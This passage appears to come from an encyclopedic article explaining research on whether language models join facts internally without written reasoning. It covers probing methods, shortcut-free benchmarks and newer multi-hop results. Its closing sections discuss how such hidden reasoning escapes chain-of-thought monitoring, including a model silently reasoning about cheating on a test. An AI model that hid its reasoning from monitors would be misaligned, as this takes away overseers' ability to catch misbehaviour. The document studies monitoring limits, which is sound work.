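She also contributed to much larger projects. For *Scaling Language Models*, the 80-author report on Gopher, she and two colleagues tested whether the model could tell true claims from false ones after seeing a few examples, without fine-tuning. Fact-checking was one of the areas that improved most with model size. *Gemini* (2023), the report on Google's first Gemini models, also lists her among its many contributors.

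## Can language models join two facts without writing out the steps?

To complete the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person would first work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother was called Lula. Each step is called a hop, and Stevie Wonder, whom the sentence never names, is the bridge entity that joins the two facts. A language model can write out such steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. Gribovskaya co-wrote two papers on whether models can also do latent reasoning, which means joining the facts inside the network without writing the intermediate answer.

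Gribovskaya wrote both papers with the same four people: Sohee Yang and Sebastian Riedel, both of Google DeepMind and University College London; Nora Kassner of Google DeepMind; and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Google Research. Yang is the first author of both papers, and Geva and Riedel are the corresponding authors.

The first paper's main practical reason for studying this is related to the problem of outdated knowledge. If an engineer corrects one fact in a model's parameters, the correction carries over to any facts the model derives from it, but the engineer has to find and correct each related fact that the model has memorised separately. Yang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which corrections to single facts failed to spread. The second paper adds that answering without written steps would take less computation. It also gives a safety reason for studying the question,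 which is that latent reasoning is "less visible and hard to monitor". People may notice something wrong in a written chain of thought, but they can't read what happens inside the network.

### Looking for the bridge inside the network

For the first paper, the team built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In one type, the answer is the mother of a song's singer, and in another it is the president of the country with a certain anthem. The team used Meta's openly available LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

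They didn't simply count right answers, because a model can answer correctly from memory of the combined fact. They looked at the network's intermediate states instead. LLaMA-2 passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of the text. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next piece. The team applied the same conversion early, to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" in an intermediate layer. This gives the entity recall score:

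recall(x) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W)ₛ

Here x is the hidden state, LayerNorm rescales it, and the matrix W turns it into one score for each piece in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The first piece of the bridge entity's name is s, and a high score for s means the hidden state already points towards Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they replaced "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the score for Stevie Wonder was higher with the right song. By chance this would happen half the time. In the best layer, it happened in 71% of cases for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest. In a second version, they kept the song and changed the relation, for instance to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", and the rates were 63%, 64% and 76%.

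Having Stevie Wonder in the hidden state doesn't mean that the model uses him to find the mother. For the second hop, the team compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt with those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The consistency score is

consistency = ½ Σᵢ p₁(i) log p₂(i) + ½ Σᵢ p₂(i) log p₁(i)

where p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities of piece i coming next after the one-hop and two-hop prompts. The score compares the model with itself, so it works even if the model has the wrong name for the mother.

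They then nudged the hidden state towards the bridge entity:

x̂ = x + α∇recall(x)

The gradient ∇recall(x) is the direction in which the recall score rises fastest, and α is the size of the nudge. The rest of the network then runs from the altered state. If consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero, the model seems to be using the bridge entity, and the second hop counts as a success. A network with random parameters succeeds half the time. LLaMA-2's peak success rates were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.61 from the smallest model to the largest. The second hop was weaker than the first and did not improve with size.

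For the 7-billion-parameter model, both hops succeeded together in at most 46% of cases, against 25% by chance. The hops' separate success rates peaked at 71% and 64%, so if they were independent, both would succeed in roughly 45% of cases. This comparison is approximate because the two peaks are in neighbouring layers. The combined figure therefore adds little to the separate ones, and it doesn't show that the model joins facts nearly half the time.

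The results differ widely between types of question. For presidents of countries identified by their anthem, the largest model's first-hop frequency was 1.0 and its second-hop frequency was 0.82. Yang and colleagues report strong evidence of the full two-hop route for up to 23% of types. In their introduction they describe the route as occurring in more than 80% of cases, but the threshold they used for both hops together was 0.64, which is 0.8 squared. The 23% is their most favourable result, 12 of 52 types for the largest model when they changed the starting entity, such as the song. For the middle-sized model it was 3 types.

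The team tested only one route through the network and altered one layer at a time, so they suggest that their figures may be a lower bound. The recall score is also approximate because it uses only the first piece of a name, and a piece like "Stevie" would fit Stevie Nicks as well. But they report each frequency at its best layer, which makes the results look somewhat stronger than if they had chosen the layer in advance. None of these figures measures how often a model answers correctly.

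### Removing the shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) turned to whether models answer two-hop questions correctly. Their main example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could answer correctly without working out the year, because Johansson's name and "United States" appear together in many texts, or because the United States is a good guess for almost any question about a country. Shortcuts like these let a model get a two-hop question right without joining the two facts.

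The team built a test called SOCRATES to exclude them. They started from pairs of Wikidata facts that are likely to be well known separately but unlikely to appear together. They left out pairs where the answer also fits a simpler question, which rules out the Johansson example, since she was born in the United States. They also left out cases where the name reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does. This produced about 100,000 test cases.

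Next they removed every case in which the first and last entities appear in the same document. Companies rarely publish their training text, so the team instead searched 4.8 billion unique documents from six public training collections. Only 7,232 cases remained. This search can't prove that a particular model never saw the two entities together, but scores for some types of question stayed high when the team extended the check to the whole web with Google Search.

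Because a model could still guess, the team also gave each model versions of the question without the key information, for example asking about the year "the person" was born without naming anyone. If a model answered both the full question and a stripped version correctly, they dropped the case for that model. They also dropped answers that listed several candidates or wrote out the intermediate step. Latent composability is the share a model gets right of the remaining cases where it answers both single-fact questions correctly.

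The researchers tested 41 models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, scored 7.6% without written steps and 92.8% with them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% without written steps. Models almost never got a question right without written steps and wrong with them. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. On the cases that counted for both models, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points.

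The overall scores hide a large difference between types of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, they scored 5.7% and 6.7%. According to the paper's breakdown, the bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 cases, or about 96%, and a country in only 166. Most of the year questions ask who won a Nobel Prize or which city hosted an event in the year someone was born. The overall scores therefore mostly reflect performance on years. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% on a test with equal numbers of country and year questions. The imbalance arose because the filtering removed most cases of some types, whose first and last entities often appear together.

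Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because training text often presents facts about a country together or in combination. That would help a model learn to join them, but it also makes it harder to rule out every shortcut. The team found some independent support in Mistral 7B, a small open model whose hidden states contained the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

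To see how much the filtering mattered, they built a second test with almost the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts, and scores were about three times as high. They also checked an earlier set of two-hop questions about celebrities. In 85% of those questions, the first and last entities appeared together somewhere in a single public training collection.

The cleanest evidence comes from a small number of cases in OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers published all its training text, in order, along with saved versions from throughout training. The team could check directly that the first and last entities never appeared together in the training text. They found 110 cases where the model learned both single facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in only 13 of them, and in 12 of those it did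 so after learning the single facts, which is what one would expect if it was joining them.

### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Yang and Geva also worked with Biran, Gottesman and colleagues on *Hopping Too Late* (2024), which examines why models fail to join two facts. They extracted hidden states from six open models and inserted them into a different prompt that makes the model describe whatever the state represents. In LLaMA-2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity typically first appeared around layer 8 and the final answer around layer 17. This suggests that models fail when the bridge entity emerges too late. Text goes through the layers only once, in order, so it may already have passed the layers that hold the second fact.

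To test this, the team took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one, and let the network continue. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, this produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers. Those pairs were chosen with hindsight, so the figure shows that many failures were fixable, but not that the method would fix 66% of them in practice. The timing evidence is mixed. The bridge entity appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers.

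Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided shortcuts in a different way, by teaching models made-up facts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and three smaller models on facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned each fact and could usually combine two of them when they wrote out the steps. When the models had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance, even though their training included 450 worked examples of combining such facts about other people.

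The researchers then forced one of the models to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, so that they were in the right order. The model still failed, so hopping too late can't be the only explanation, at least for facts learned through fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns Hay as an output when it learns whom Russ married, and as an input when it learns where Hay was born, and that the two internal forms don't match. Writing "Hay" down solves this, because the model then reads the name back as an input.

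Models did succeed under other conditions. They could join made-up facts that had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt, and they could join one made-up fact to a real one. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer questions about who created that person's favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right and could recall about 65% of the real facts involved, so it joined perhaps three in ten of the pairs for which it could recall the real fact. Because the person was fictional, no shortcut could explain this. An early version of the paper put more weight on the finding that models "completely fail". The revised version concludes that they are capable of latent two-hop reasoning, and warns that artificial tests can understate their abilities while shortcuts can overstate them.

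*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Models reliably joined two facts when the second hop resembled their training data but failed when it didn't, even though they had learned both facts. This fits the Scala result, where the second fact came from the model's original training.

### Newer models do much better

The best models no longer score as low as they did in 2024. On 1 January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly and 34% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. The much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9% on the same test, so the improvement isn't just a result of easier questions.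 No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from SOCRATES. Greenblatt counted all questions, including those where the model may not have known the individual facts, which if anything makes the test harder. The questions also come from a limited set of templates. Greenblatt chose facts that are unlikely to appear together and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, but, unlike Yang's team, did not search training text for shortcuts. Still, the bridge in many of these questions is a year or another number. GPT-4o had scored 5.7% in 2024 when the bridge was a year, and the newer results show that this difficulty was not permanent.

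Greenblatt got part of the gain by having the models read the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, before answering. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60%, and that of Claude Opus 4 from 17% to 31%. Gemini's results are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

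Small models still struggle to join two facts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three open models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters knew nearly all the single facts in 20 chains but combined them correctly in only 11 or 12 chains. They often gave the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because some chains have obvious shortcuts, such as the one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris.

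The longest chains so far come from an informal test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning steps. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions differ in how indirectly they identify the capital.

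| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last one down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the last one down the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates the limit at roughly four or five hops for Astra and two or three for Sol when some of the facts are fairly rare. The test has no error bars, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

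Astra reportedly has an unusual looped, or recurrent, design, in which information goes through some of the same layers more than once. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes researchers' worries that this design could lead to models with opaque reasoning, and OpenAI's assurance that it wants chains of thought to remain interpretable. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they put a late hidden state back into an early layer, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looping as a remedy for failures on two-hop questions. Subramani thinks looping is a likely reason for Astra's results, whereas OpenAI attributes them to a more intelligent model, and comparing two models that differ in many ways can't show which explanation is right.

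The newer results strengthen the safety concern in the second paper, since they show models doing several steps of reasoning that nobody can read. But two-hop trivia is only a rough guide to what a model could hide. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model reasoning about how to cheat on a test might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, where joining them is easier. They recommend testing monitoring directly, by giving models realistic tasks and checking whether a second model that reads their chain of thought catches misbehaviour.
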